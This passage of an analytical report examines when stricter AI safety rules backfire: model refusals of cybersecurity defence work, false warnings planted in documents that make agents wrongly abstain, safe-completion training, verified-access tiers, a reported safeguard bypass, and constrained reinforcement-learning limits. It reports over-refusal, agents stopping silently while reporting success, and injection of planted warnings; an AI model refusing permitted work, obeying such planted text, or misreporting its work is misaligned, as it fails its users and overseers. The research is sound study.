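|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 | 99 |
| 80% | None | 40 | 99 |
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 20 |

The same refusal rule lowers total harm in the first and last rows but raises it in the middle row, where misusers can switch models and legitimate users can't. Bianco thinks cybersecurity is like the middle row because attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while most security teams depend on commercial models that do.

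David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further after the Hugging Face disclosure, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This amounts to saying that s_m is close to 1. That may well be true for log analysis, which GLM-5.2 evidently does well enough, but a model that can analyse an attack can't necessarily carry one out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also argued that defenders need open models, though Forlini notes that his business is built around them.

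*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) provides some data on what attackers can get elsewhere. On 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Attackers can therefore get much more from an open model, though it still gave prohibited answers less than half the time. The true value of s_m could be higher, because attackers can reword their requests or strip out a model's safety training, or lower, because an answer that breaks a rule may be too poor to help anyone.

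### Refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people who are authorized to defend a system. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024, so current models may have quite different rates.

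The models most often refused prompts about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8% of these prompts, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident. They never refused log analysis. The filters blocked that task at Hugging Face, probably because the log there was full of real attack code. Newer filters can also be triggered by material the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's help pages, the filters for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files and search results.

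The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. But they were responding to more than these words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only the presence of such words or a claim of authorisation did so 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models seem to have learned to avoid a broad range of suspicious-sounding requests, which includes much defensive work.

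The model refused more often when students said their work was authorised. When they said they were on the defending team or taking part in a competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% otherwise. These students may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical content. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of this fall could be chance, because the model might answer a refused prompt on a second attempt even if the wording stayed the same.

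Campbell and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, and for these students it was. But anyone can claim to be authorised, and the model has no way to check. By Bayes' rule, the claim should make the model more suspicious if attackers make it more often than defenders do. The published refusal rates imply that only 5% to 6% of the student defenders' prompts included such a claim. If more than 6% of attackers' prompts do, the claim is evidence that the user is an attacker. This seems plausible, since Campbell and colleagues note that attackers often invent authorisation to get around refusals. A model could therefore be right in general to grow more suspicious of users who make the claim, even if it was wrong about every student in the competition.

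Campbell and colleagues probably overestimated the refusal rates. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" a harmful purpose, so a full answer with a warning could count as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, the search labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%.

The study also doesn't show that refusals let any attacker in. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They worry that refusals would hinder autonomous agents more than students, who can rephrase a request or do the work by hand. An agent might skip the refused step, leave the system exposed and report that the job was done. They didn't test this, although agents in *AgentAbstain* sometimes stopped without telling the user.

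### False warnings in documents

An outsider can also deliberately make an agent refuse. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, took 51 pairs of tasks from *AgentAbstain* and planted a false warning in text the agent would read while doing legitimate work. The warning was not to proceed, but it came from an unverified outside source. The official records showed no restriction, so the right response was to carry on, after checking the records if necessary.

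Xiao ran three models with their usual instructions and again with an instruction to put caution first. Under the cautious instruction, the models were to look for any sign of risk before a consequential action, and to stop and report it if they found one. Xiao counted an agent as wrongly abstaining if it completed the normal task but not the same task with the false warning.

| Model | Instruction | Completed the normal task | Wrongly abstained after the warning |
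|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Usual | 96% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Caution first | 96% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Usual | 98% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Caution first | 90% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Usual | 88% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Caution first | 71% | 41.2% |

A developer who tested the cautious version of Gemini only on normal tasks would have found no loss. The instruction made GPT-5.4 fail more of the normal tasks, which left fewer for the false warning to disrupt, so GPT-5.4 appears to have changed least. Among the tasks it completed without the warning, the instruction raised the share that the warning disrupted from 31% to 58%.

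Gemini 3 Flash had also gained the most from a stricter instruction in *AgentAbstain*, where the reasons to stop were all genuine. An agent can score well on a test like that by heeding warnings, even if it can't tell real ones from false ones.

Similarly, a stricter threshold makes it easier for an attacker to keep the agent from acting. Suppose an intruder can plant text that lowers the server agent's estimated probability of an intrusion from 0.7 to 0.4. The agent still quarantines the server if its threshold is 0.1, but if the threshold is 0.5, it leaves the server connected and the intruder keeps access.

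Xiao also tested whether agents would recognise a real restriction from the facts alone, without any warning language. In seven document-analysis tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when a document included an explicit warning about a legal hold, but never when it included only the facts behind the hold. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction, which could be chance. So an agent may obey a false warning and also miss a real but unlabelled risk. However, the explicit version also included an instruction not to proceed, so its tone may not explain the difference, and DeepSeek showed no such gap on publishing tasks.

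To fix this, Xiao labelled each source by how much the agent should trust it and told the agent to verify a warning before stopping. The agent had to stop if the official records or the content itself confirmed the risk, and continue if only an untrusted source mentioned it. The next table shows how often agents completed tasks that contained a false warning.

| Tasks | Model | Usual instructions | Caution first | Verify warnings |
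|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis (15) | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis (15) | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing (16) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing (16) | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing (16) | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The remedy did much better than the caution-first instruction but only slightly better than the usual instructions, and it did worse in two of the six comparisons. For Gemini, deleting the caution-first instruction would have worked at least as well. The small differences are weak evidence because there were few tasks and most were run only once.

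An agent told to verify warnings must also still stop when the risk is real. In seven publishing tasks that contained confidential material, Gemini disclosed it four times with its usual instructions and once when told to verify warnings. GPT-5.4 went from two disclosures to three, and DeepSeek from three to two. These numbers are too small to show whether verification protects secrets, but all three models still disclosed some when told to verify.

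The experiment also made verification easier than it would be in practice. Xiao supplied the trust labels, but a company would need its own way to establish where each piece of text came from. Forging a label usually made little difference, apparently because agents also checked the official records. When Xiao altered those records as well, agents stopped in at least 93% of the document-analysis tasks. Stopping was the correct response given the altered records, so the remedy protects an agent only if attackers can't edit them.

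### Partial answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that a model makes worse mistakes when it is trained only to answer in full or refuse outright. Such a model learns to judge the request but learns little about which details to leave out of an answer, so when it wrongly judges a request to be harmless, it may give everything the user asked for. In one example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question that could have had a harmless purpose, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

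Yuan and colleagues instead trained models on the safety of the answer. Each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed, dangerous answer might score h = 1 for helpfulness but s = 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal has s = 1 but an h close to 0, so it earns little. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Offering a safe alternative also counts as helpful, so the model can earn a reward even when it must decline the request.

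Under this reward, a slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a perfectly safe one if it is helpful enough, so the reward isn't a strict limit. For example, an answer with s = 0.8 and h = 0.9 earns 0.72. Designers who use the method therefore have to make sure the safety score falls quickly as answers become more dangerous.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained with the new method and the other was trained to refuse. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and the new version's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more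 helpful in 30%. But in a separate automated test, the new version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

The biggest difference in severity was between o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with the new method. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new method may not explain the whole difference. The results suggest that a different kind of rule can do less harm than refusal. They don't show whether stricter refusal training does more harm than a looser version, because no one compared the two.

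*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change, in which the model still refuses but explains why and suggests something safer. Either approach would help a person who wants to understand a subject or needs to be pointed elsewhere. Neither would have helped Hugging Face much, because its team needed a model to read the actual attack code, not to explain how intrusions work in general.

### Verifying who is asking

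Providers can instead relax the rules for people whose identity and work they have checked. An approved account is much harder to fake than a claim of authorisation, so it is much better evidence of the user's likely purpose.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard filters. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for jobs such as malware analysis and checking that a software fix works. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI designed this model to refuse fewer security requests than GPT-5.5, not to be significantly more capable. OpenAI says its safeguards still block approved defenders from malicious activity such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. It also requires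 them to protect their accounts against phishing, presumably because a stolen account would give an attacker the same access.

Verification helps only those who have it when an attack begins, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme after the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, argued on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that defenders shouldn't rely on special permission: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Even an approved defender could be refused during an attack. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that even verified users might get a full answer to a request one day and a refusal to the same request the next.

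Refusals have led some security companies to combine several models and run open-weight ones themselves, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). This is a reasonable solution for a company with enough expertise. But a provider that records fewer wrongful refusals can't assume that its filters have improved, because the users who were wrongly refused may have switched to other models. The provider can no longer monitor what those users do.

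### A weaker model as the fallback

Anthropic's Fable models pass many blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic says that users can see when this happens and that some requests still get no answer. When a request is passed on, the harm to a legitimate user depends on how much worse the less capable model's answer is, and someone seeking to misuse the model gets only what the less capable one can offer.

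Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a stricter filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

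Anthropic's own tests suggest that the stricter filter directly prevented very little misuse, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the terms used earlier, s_m was close to 1. If the filter had no other effect, even a small loss for programmers could make the change a reversal. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day. If the filter helped bring this about, as seems likely, most of those programmers were better off with a strict Fable 5 than with none.

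Anthropic also blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Requests have to look clearly safe to get through, so the filters are more likely to catch dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Separately, it lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that the filters aren't meant to block, and says any blocks are likely to be false positives. Hugging Face hasn't named the providers whose filters stopped its investigation, but Anthropic's example shows that filters can sometimes block a task that the provider's written policy clearly allows.

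Fable 5's filters were broadest in biology. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expects the update to help most with everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means or what might be causing a symptom. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

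Anthropic doesn't report whether the original filter harmed anyone's health. The harm per question was probably small, since people still got an answer from a capable model. An outright refusal could be much worse if the person has no doctor to ask or decides that the symptom can't be serious. *IatroBench* shows that models can leave out advice a patient badly needs, but its omission scores don't separate outright refusals from incomplete answers. A bare refusal may be even riskier for someone in a mental health crisis, because it could discourage them from asking anyone else.

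### Misuse that nobody sees

Public evidence about refusals comes mostly from legitimate users who were blocked, so it makes refusals look worse than they are. Hugging Face could describe exactly which requests failed and what it did next, but an attacker who gives up after a refusal publishes nothing. The provider usually can't tell whether that person was dangerous, curious or already using another model.

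Anthropic justified its original biology filter by this kind of hidden harm. It found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that were not available anywhere else, and it considered the possible harm catastrophic. In the inequality, this means s_m is close to 0 and D is enormous. If blocking a question does 1 unit of harm and a successful biological attack does a billion, blocking all biology questions lowers total harm as long as more than about one question in a billion would have led to an attack. No experiment could measure a rate that low, so the decision depends on expert judgement about what the model adds to an attacker's abilities.

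The same argument could justify blocking almost anything, because a large enough D outweighs any number of frustrated users. One safeguard is to compare the model with what people can already use, as Anthropic did with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It now says it wants to block Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't find it. The right rule may therefore become looser over time. Once an open-weight model can do a task as well as the restricted one, refusing the task no longer stops a capable attacker, though it still hinders defenders who can't switch.

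Whether refusals make outcomes worse also depends on what the developer would have done without them. Anthropic says that a more precise biology filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and that the company would have delayed the model's release until it was ready. Users with questions about other subjects would have had to wait too. The better filter later let far more harmless questions through, and Anthropic says it verified that the filter still generally catches the dangerous ones. In hindsight, the original filter was therefore stricter than necessary, but the better one was not available when the model was released.

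## Tighter cost limits in reinforcement learning

Most of the rules described so far apply to one decision at a time, by blocking an action, sending it for approval or refusing a request. A cost limit instead applies to a whole task, and training has to find a policy that stays under it. Because it restricts harm directly, it avoids some of the problems with confidence thresholds, but lowering it can still make outcomes worse.

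The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. As before, the designer wants the highest expected reward with an expected cost of at most d, and both are now sums over the steps:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

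The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. In a typical simulated test, a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches a hazard, and the limit is 25 per episode (one attempt at the task).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Lagrangian method as often the most practical way to train such a policy. It turns the limit into a price. The agent learns to maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where the multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, λ changes to

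max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty therefore grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 35 per episode raises λ by 0.1 each round.

Once training settles, lowering the cost limit by one more unit loses about λ units of reward. If the reward fairly measures the good the agent does, tightening the limit is worthwhile only while a unit of cost is worse than losing λ units of reward. This is the break-even rule for confidence thresholds in another form.

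Lowering a limit can increase even the harm being measured if the limit applies to each step rather than to the whole task, or if training can't produce an agent that meets it. A limit on an average or a probability can also make the agent act strangely as it learns more about its situation.

### Safer each second, riskier overall

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a road 10 metres wide. At 2 metres per second it has a 0.2% chance of a collision each second, and at 0.5 metres per second it has a 0.1% chance. The fast crossing takes 5 seconds, for a total risk of 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1.0%. The slow one takes 20 seconds, for a total risk of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2.0%. If a designer lowers the permitted risk per second from 0.2% to 0.1%, the robot has to cross at the slower speed, which roughly doubles its total risk of a collision.

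In general, if the risk per second at speed v is h(v), the risk of the whole crossing is about 10h(v)/v. Slowing down helps only if it reduces the risk per second by a larger factor than it reduces the speed. Suppose that traffic adds a constant risk and the robot's own speed adds a risk that grows with its square, so that h(v) = 0.0933 + 0.0267v², in per cent. This formula matches both of the speeds above. If the robot always goes as fast as the limit allows, it gets these results:

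| Permitted risk per second | Speed | Time on the road | Risk of the whole crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% | 4 m/s | 2.5 seconds | 1.3% |
| 0.2% | 2 m/s | 5 seconds | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 m/s | 20 seconds | 2.0% |
| 0.095% | 0.25 m/s | 40 seconds | 3.7% |

The first tightening makes the robot safer. The best speed is about 1.9 metres per second, and any limit that forces the robot to go much slower raises the total risk.

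The designer can avoid this problem by limiting the risk of the whole crossing, as a constrained Markov decision process is meant to do, and counting late collisions in full. A limit of 1% would then permit the crossing at 2 metres per second and rule out the slow one. Discounting can bring the problem back. If the robot makes 20 decisions a second and γ is 0.99, the value *CSPO* uses in its experiments, the discounted risk is 0.63% for the fast crossing and 0.49% for the slow one, because most of the slow crossing happens late enough to be heavily discounted. A limit of 0.5% on the discounted risk would permit only the slow crossing.

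*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a risk limit that tightens automatically, one step at a time. In the paper's simulation, a car has to merge onto a highway while the traffic keeps changing. The software forecasts how much the traffic will change and compares this with the changes from which the agent has recovered safely. If the forecast change is larger, a shield lowers the permitted risk of each action. The shield replaces any action that exceeds the new limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a conservative fallback if no action is permitted.

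Tomashevskiy proves that replacing a blocked action with the least risky permitted one never raises the predicted risk of the next step, assuming the software ranks actions by their true risk, up to a bounded error. Tomashevskiy describes this as a local guarantee. Such a guarantee may not make the whole task safer, as the road example shows. Each second at the slower speed is safer than a second at the faster one, so the slow robot satisfies the guarantee throughout its crossing, even though the crossing as a whole is twice as dangerous.

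Violations, which included collisions and driving too close to another car, became rarer in the experiments. In a window that began 3,000 steps after each change in traffic, the share of steps with a violation fell from 7.0% without the method to 3.1% with the shield. But these are rates per step, and Tomashevskiy doesn't fully analyze how well the cars did their task. If the shielded cars took 2.3 times as long to merge, each merge would involve about as many violations as before.

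Adding a second safeguard to the shield had mixed results. This safeguard penalized risky actions during training when the forecast change was large. With both, the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change fell from 5.1% to 4.4%, which could be chance. But the later rate rose from 3.1% to 4.0%, and the worst rate over any 1,000 steps rose from 3.4% to 5.4%. Tomashevskiy attributes this to interactions between the two mechanisms. Of the results in this group of studies, this is the closest to a measured reversal, although it comes from adding a safeguard rather than lowering a limit.

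### Limits that training can't meet

If even the safest policy costs more than d, no policy satisfies the limit. For a small problem with known probabilities, engineers can look for the best policy with a linear program, and the solver will report that the problem is infeasible and return no policy. The Lagrangian method gives no such warning. The cost stays above the limit, so λ keeps rising until it reaches a cap or the reward hardly matters. In theory, the agent then learns to minimise measured cost, but it has almost no incentive to do its job or to avoid harm that the cost doesn't measure.

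A strict limit may keep an agent overcautious long after it has learned to avoid the harm, even when some policy can meet the limit. Costs can't be negative, so the penalty weight λ can fall by at most ηd per round, where η is the step size and d is the cost limit. If a bad run of episodes raises λ by 2.5 and η = 0.01, λ takes at least 10 rounds to come back down at a limit of 25, but at least 250 at a limit of 1. At a limit of zero, λ can never fall, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO*.

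Elsewhere, the penalty tends to swing, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the objective for the penalty multiplier λ is λ(d − c). Because this is linear in λ, its exact minimum is no penalty while the cost is under the limit and the largest possible penalty once it is over. Adjusting λ in small steps avoids this sudden switch, but the penalty then lags behind the agent's behaviour, so it is too weak when violations begin and too strong after they have stopped.

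*CSPO* measured how quickly simulated robots got back under a cost limit of 25 after exceeding it during training. A standard Lagrangian method took an average of 7.1 epochs of 20,000 steps each on a navigation task, and 26.3 epochs on a running task. *CSPO* adds a temporary penalty during violations, which is stronger the less the cost responds to changes in the policy. This reduced the recovery times to 3.1 and 8.2 epochs. On another navigation task, *CSPO* also recovered sooner than the standard method but exceeded the limit more often, an average of 104 times compared with 83.

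The proof in *CSPO* assumes that some policy can keep its cost below the limit by some margin. No policy can do this when the limit is zero, the value a cautious designer might most want to set.

Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method, looks for the best policy close to the current one that meets the cost limit. If there is none, it ignores the reward and reduces cost as quickly as it can. Wagner and colleagues show how this can trap an agent. In a simplified version of their example, entering a room earns a reward, and inside the room one action is safe while another may cause harm. The best policy is to always enter and act safely, which has no cost. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to act safely inside can reduce its cost by entering less often, and the method never makes it enter more often again. An agent that entered half the time at the start can therefore never earn more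 than half the reward of the best policy.

Their own method requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available among nearby policies, 75% in the main experiments. For finite problems and idealised updates, they prove that any fraction above zero and below 100% leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. Requiring the full reduction every time leads to the same cost but can end with less reward.

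### What happened when researchers varied the limit

Wagner and colleagues also trained ten existing methods with a cost limit of zero. On a task in which a robot steers towards goals among hazards, the methods' average costs per episode ranged from 8.7 to 110. The safest method, C-TRPO, had no violations in 88% of episodes, but its reward was negative, which means the robot tended to move away from its goals. In videos of a similar task, robots trained with C-TRPO and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) avoided the area where they could do the task.

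They repeated the training for four of these methods with a limit of 15. The table shows results for the same steering task. Its reward columns give the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

| Method | Episodes without a violation, limit 15 | Episodes without a violation, limit 0 | Reward, limit 15 | Reward, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82% | 79% | −0.18 | 0.09 |
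| RCPO | 71% | 85% | 1.0 | −0.01 |
| CPO | 69% | 86% | 0.29 | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | 66% | 88% | 1.2 | −2.2 |

Across four tasks, the stricter limit led to more episodes without a violation in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception is TRPO-Lagrangian in the table, where the difference of three percentage points is well within the variation between training runs.

Other experiments had similar results. *CSPO* tested several limits on one navigation task, and its method kept returning quickly to each. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents rely on vision, found that a standard Lagrangian method kept to each limit tested and earned less reward under tighter ones. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) found policies that satisfied every limit it tested on two tasks. Its method gives the agent a small bonus for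 staying under the limit, which changes smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus levels off because otherwise the agent could earn more by staying far from any danger than by reaching its goal.

None of these experiments found that a stricter limit reliably caused more violations, but they did find that it made the agents much less useful. A simulated robot that never reaches its goal harms nobody, so the benchmarks can't show whether the same loss would make outcomes worse overall in settings where failing at the task does harm. Results from small simulated robots also may not carry over to agents built on language models.

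A strict limit can still give false reassurance if people assume the agent meets it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to choose how long to wait before their next control signal, with a budget of 0.01 for predicted violations. The final agents broke the hard safety limit 59% of the time when flying a quadrotor and 43% of the time when balancing a pendulum, though the pendulum figure varied hugely between training runs. These agents were trained with a Lagrangian method, which penalised violations but did not block them. A version that overrode dangerous choices had no violations, but it relied on always having a safe action to substitute.

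The number of violations alone can be misleading. In one running task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its budget more often than another (15.8% compared with 12.3%). But it went over by about 13 units each time, while the other went over by about 20, so its overall average excess was lower. If harm grows with the excess, the method with more violations did less harm.

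### Filters with nothing left to permit

Engineers often enforce limits after training, with a filter that checks each action before the robot carries it out. A common design uses a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter requires the margin to shrink no faster than a fixed proportion of what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 1 metre away at up to 1 metre per second. This limit falls as the robot gets closer, so it never hits the wall. At each moment, the filter selects the permitted action closest to the policy's proposed action.

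*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists infeasibility and deadlock among the main unsolved problems with these filters. In a deadlock, the filter still permits some actions, but the ones it selects don't bring the robot closer to its goal. For example, if the goal is directly behind a pillar, the policy keeps outputting a command to drive straight ahead. The filter replaces this with the closest permitted action, which is to drive more and more slowly, and the robot stops in front of the pillar even though it could have driven round it.

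Infeasibility means that no action is permitted at all. Suppose a robot is in a narrow corridor and two carts roll towards it from opposite ends, each at 1 metre per second. It must keep a clearance of m metres from both, with α = 1. If the margins beyond the required clearance are h₁ behind the robot and h₂ ahead of it, its forward speed u must satisfy

1 − h₁ ≤ u ≤ h₂ − 1.

Such a speed exists only if h₁ + h₂ is at least 2, so with a clearance of m metres the carts must be at least 2m + 2 metres apart. With a clearance of 1 metre, the filter permits no speed once the carts are less than 4 metres apart. Raising the clearance to 2 metres increases this distance to 6 metres, which the carts reach one second earlier. The stricter filter therefore has to switch to the fallback sooner, even though there is more room left for a sensible manoeuvre.

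A bad fallback can then do more damage than the filter prevents. If someone lowers the permitted risk to 0.09% per second while the robot in the earlier example is halfway across the road, no speed satisfies the rule, because even standing still has a risk of 0.093% per second. A fallback that always chooses the least risky action for the next second will stop the robot in traffic and keep it there. The chance of a collision is 5.4% after one minute and 43% after ten. Driving off the road at 2 metres per second would take 2.5 seconds and add a risk of only 0.5%.

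The usual fix is to let the filter break the rule slightly when no action satisfies it. The filter adds a *slack variable* δ, relaxes the requirement to dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ, and incurs a penalty that grows with δ. The robot between the carts then always has an action available. Kushwaha and Biron warn that engineers have to tune this penalty by hand, and that slack may hide errors in the robot's model of its surroundings. If the penalty is too low, the filter reduces safety unnecessarily. Slack also wouldn't save the robot in the road, because the rule would still cover only the next second. That robot needs a rule that compares complete plans for getting out of danger.

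### A plan that stops making sense

Limits on averages have a less obvious problem, which Haviv described in 1996. Suppose a robot delivers medicine every day, and half of the days are foggy. In fog, its only route has a 2% risk of a collision. On clear days it can take a fast route with a 1% risk, or a slow route that has no collision risk but delivers the medicine late. Its average risk over all days must not exceed 1.25%.

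If the robot always took the fast route on clear days, its average risk would be 0.5 × (2% + 1%), or 1.5%, which is too high. So if it must choose one route for all clear days, it takes the slow one. But on any clear day, the fast route has a risk of only 1%, which is under the limit. The medicine arrives late because of the danger of fog, which the robot doesn't face that day. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) recounts Haviv's example, which has the same structure. Its frequencies of 0.2 and 0.1 average to 0.15, which breaks the limit.

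This seems to contradict Bellman's principle, a foundation of reinforcement learning, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. It also makes the effect of a limit depend on how often the agent replans. If the robot applied the 1.25% limit afresh each morning, it would take the fast route on clear days but find no permitted route in fog, so patients would get no medicine on half the days.

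Tightening the limit can increase total harm here. Suppose a collision causes 100 units of harm and a late delivery causes 3. Under a limit of 1.5%, the robot takes the fast route on every clear day, and harm averages 1.5 units a day. Under a limit of 1.25%, it takes the slow route, and harm averages 2.5 units a day, 1 from collisions and 1.5 from late deliveries. If the robot can choose at random under the tighter limit, it can take the fast route on half of the clear days, which reduces the average to 2.

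*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* argues in response that the principle still holds if the problem changes along with the situation. In the delivery example, fog uses up 1 percentage point of the average, which leaves 0.25 points for the clear days. Since half of all days are clear, the robot's limit on a clear day is 0.5%, not 1.25%. Its plan is optimal under that limit, so it has no reason to change it. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) builds a similar idea into the planning method, which tracks a "risk-to-go" so that the plan remains optimal at every stage. The paper solves Haviv's counterexample but leaves large problems to future work. Both approaches make the plan consistent, but neither gets the medicine delivered on time, because the robot must still make up for the risk from fog on clear days.

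### When it pays not to look

In 1974, Blau pointed out that a limit on a probability can give free information a negative value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the classical reason this normally can't happen, which is that an agent free to ignore what it learns is never worse off for learning it. The paper also proves that free information can harm agents that are unsure of the probabilities themselves, if they have to act on the information.

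A limit on the probability of harm can force an agent to act in this way. Suppose an agent runs a pump whose seal has a 5% chance of being cracked, and it can inspect the seal without any loss. A sound pump produces 10 units of output. At full speed, a cracked pump produces 4 units and its leaks do 100 units of damage. At half speed, it produces 5 units and does 20 units of damage. Shutting the pump down loses 40 units of output. The agent's reward is its output, and a rule limits the probability, given what the agent knows, that it is running a cracked pump.

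| Highest permitted probability | What the agent does | Average output | Average leak damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Inspects, and runs a cracked pump at half speed | 9.75 | 1 |
| 5% | Doesn't inspect, and runs at full speed | 9.7 | 5 |
| 4% | Inspects, and shuts down a cracked pump | 7.5 | 0 |

Under the 5% limit, an agent that inspects the pump and finds a crack has to shut it down. Inspecting would lower the agent's average output from 9.7 to 7.5, so it doesn't inspect. Introducing the limit therefore makes the damage five times as great, because the agent no longer finds the cracked seals that it would have treated more gently. A slightly stricter limit of 4% solves the problem, since the agent may then run the pump only if it has inspected it. Whether tightening helps or hurts can thus depend on the limit's exact value.

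One fix is to apply the limit to the agent's whole plan, before it has observed anything. The agent can then ignore what an inspection finds, so inspecting can't make it worse off. In the pump example, the agent would inspect the pump and, if the seal was cracked, run it at half speed, because the plan as a whole would still have only a 5% chance of running a cracked pump. But many people would reasonably refuse to let an agent run a pump it knew had a cracked seal. A limit on the whole plan also caused the trouble on clear days in Haviv's problem, whereas the pump agent avoids inspecting because its limit applies afresh after each observation.

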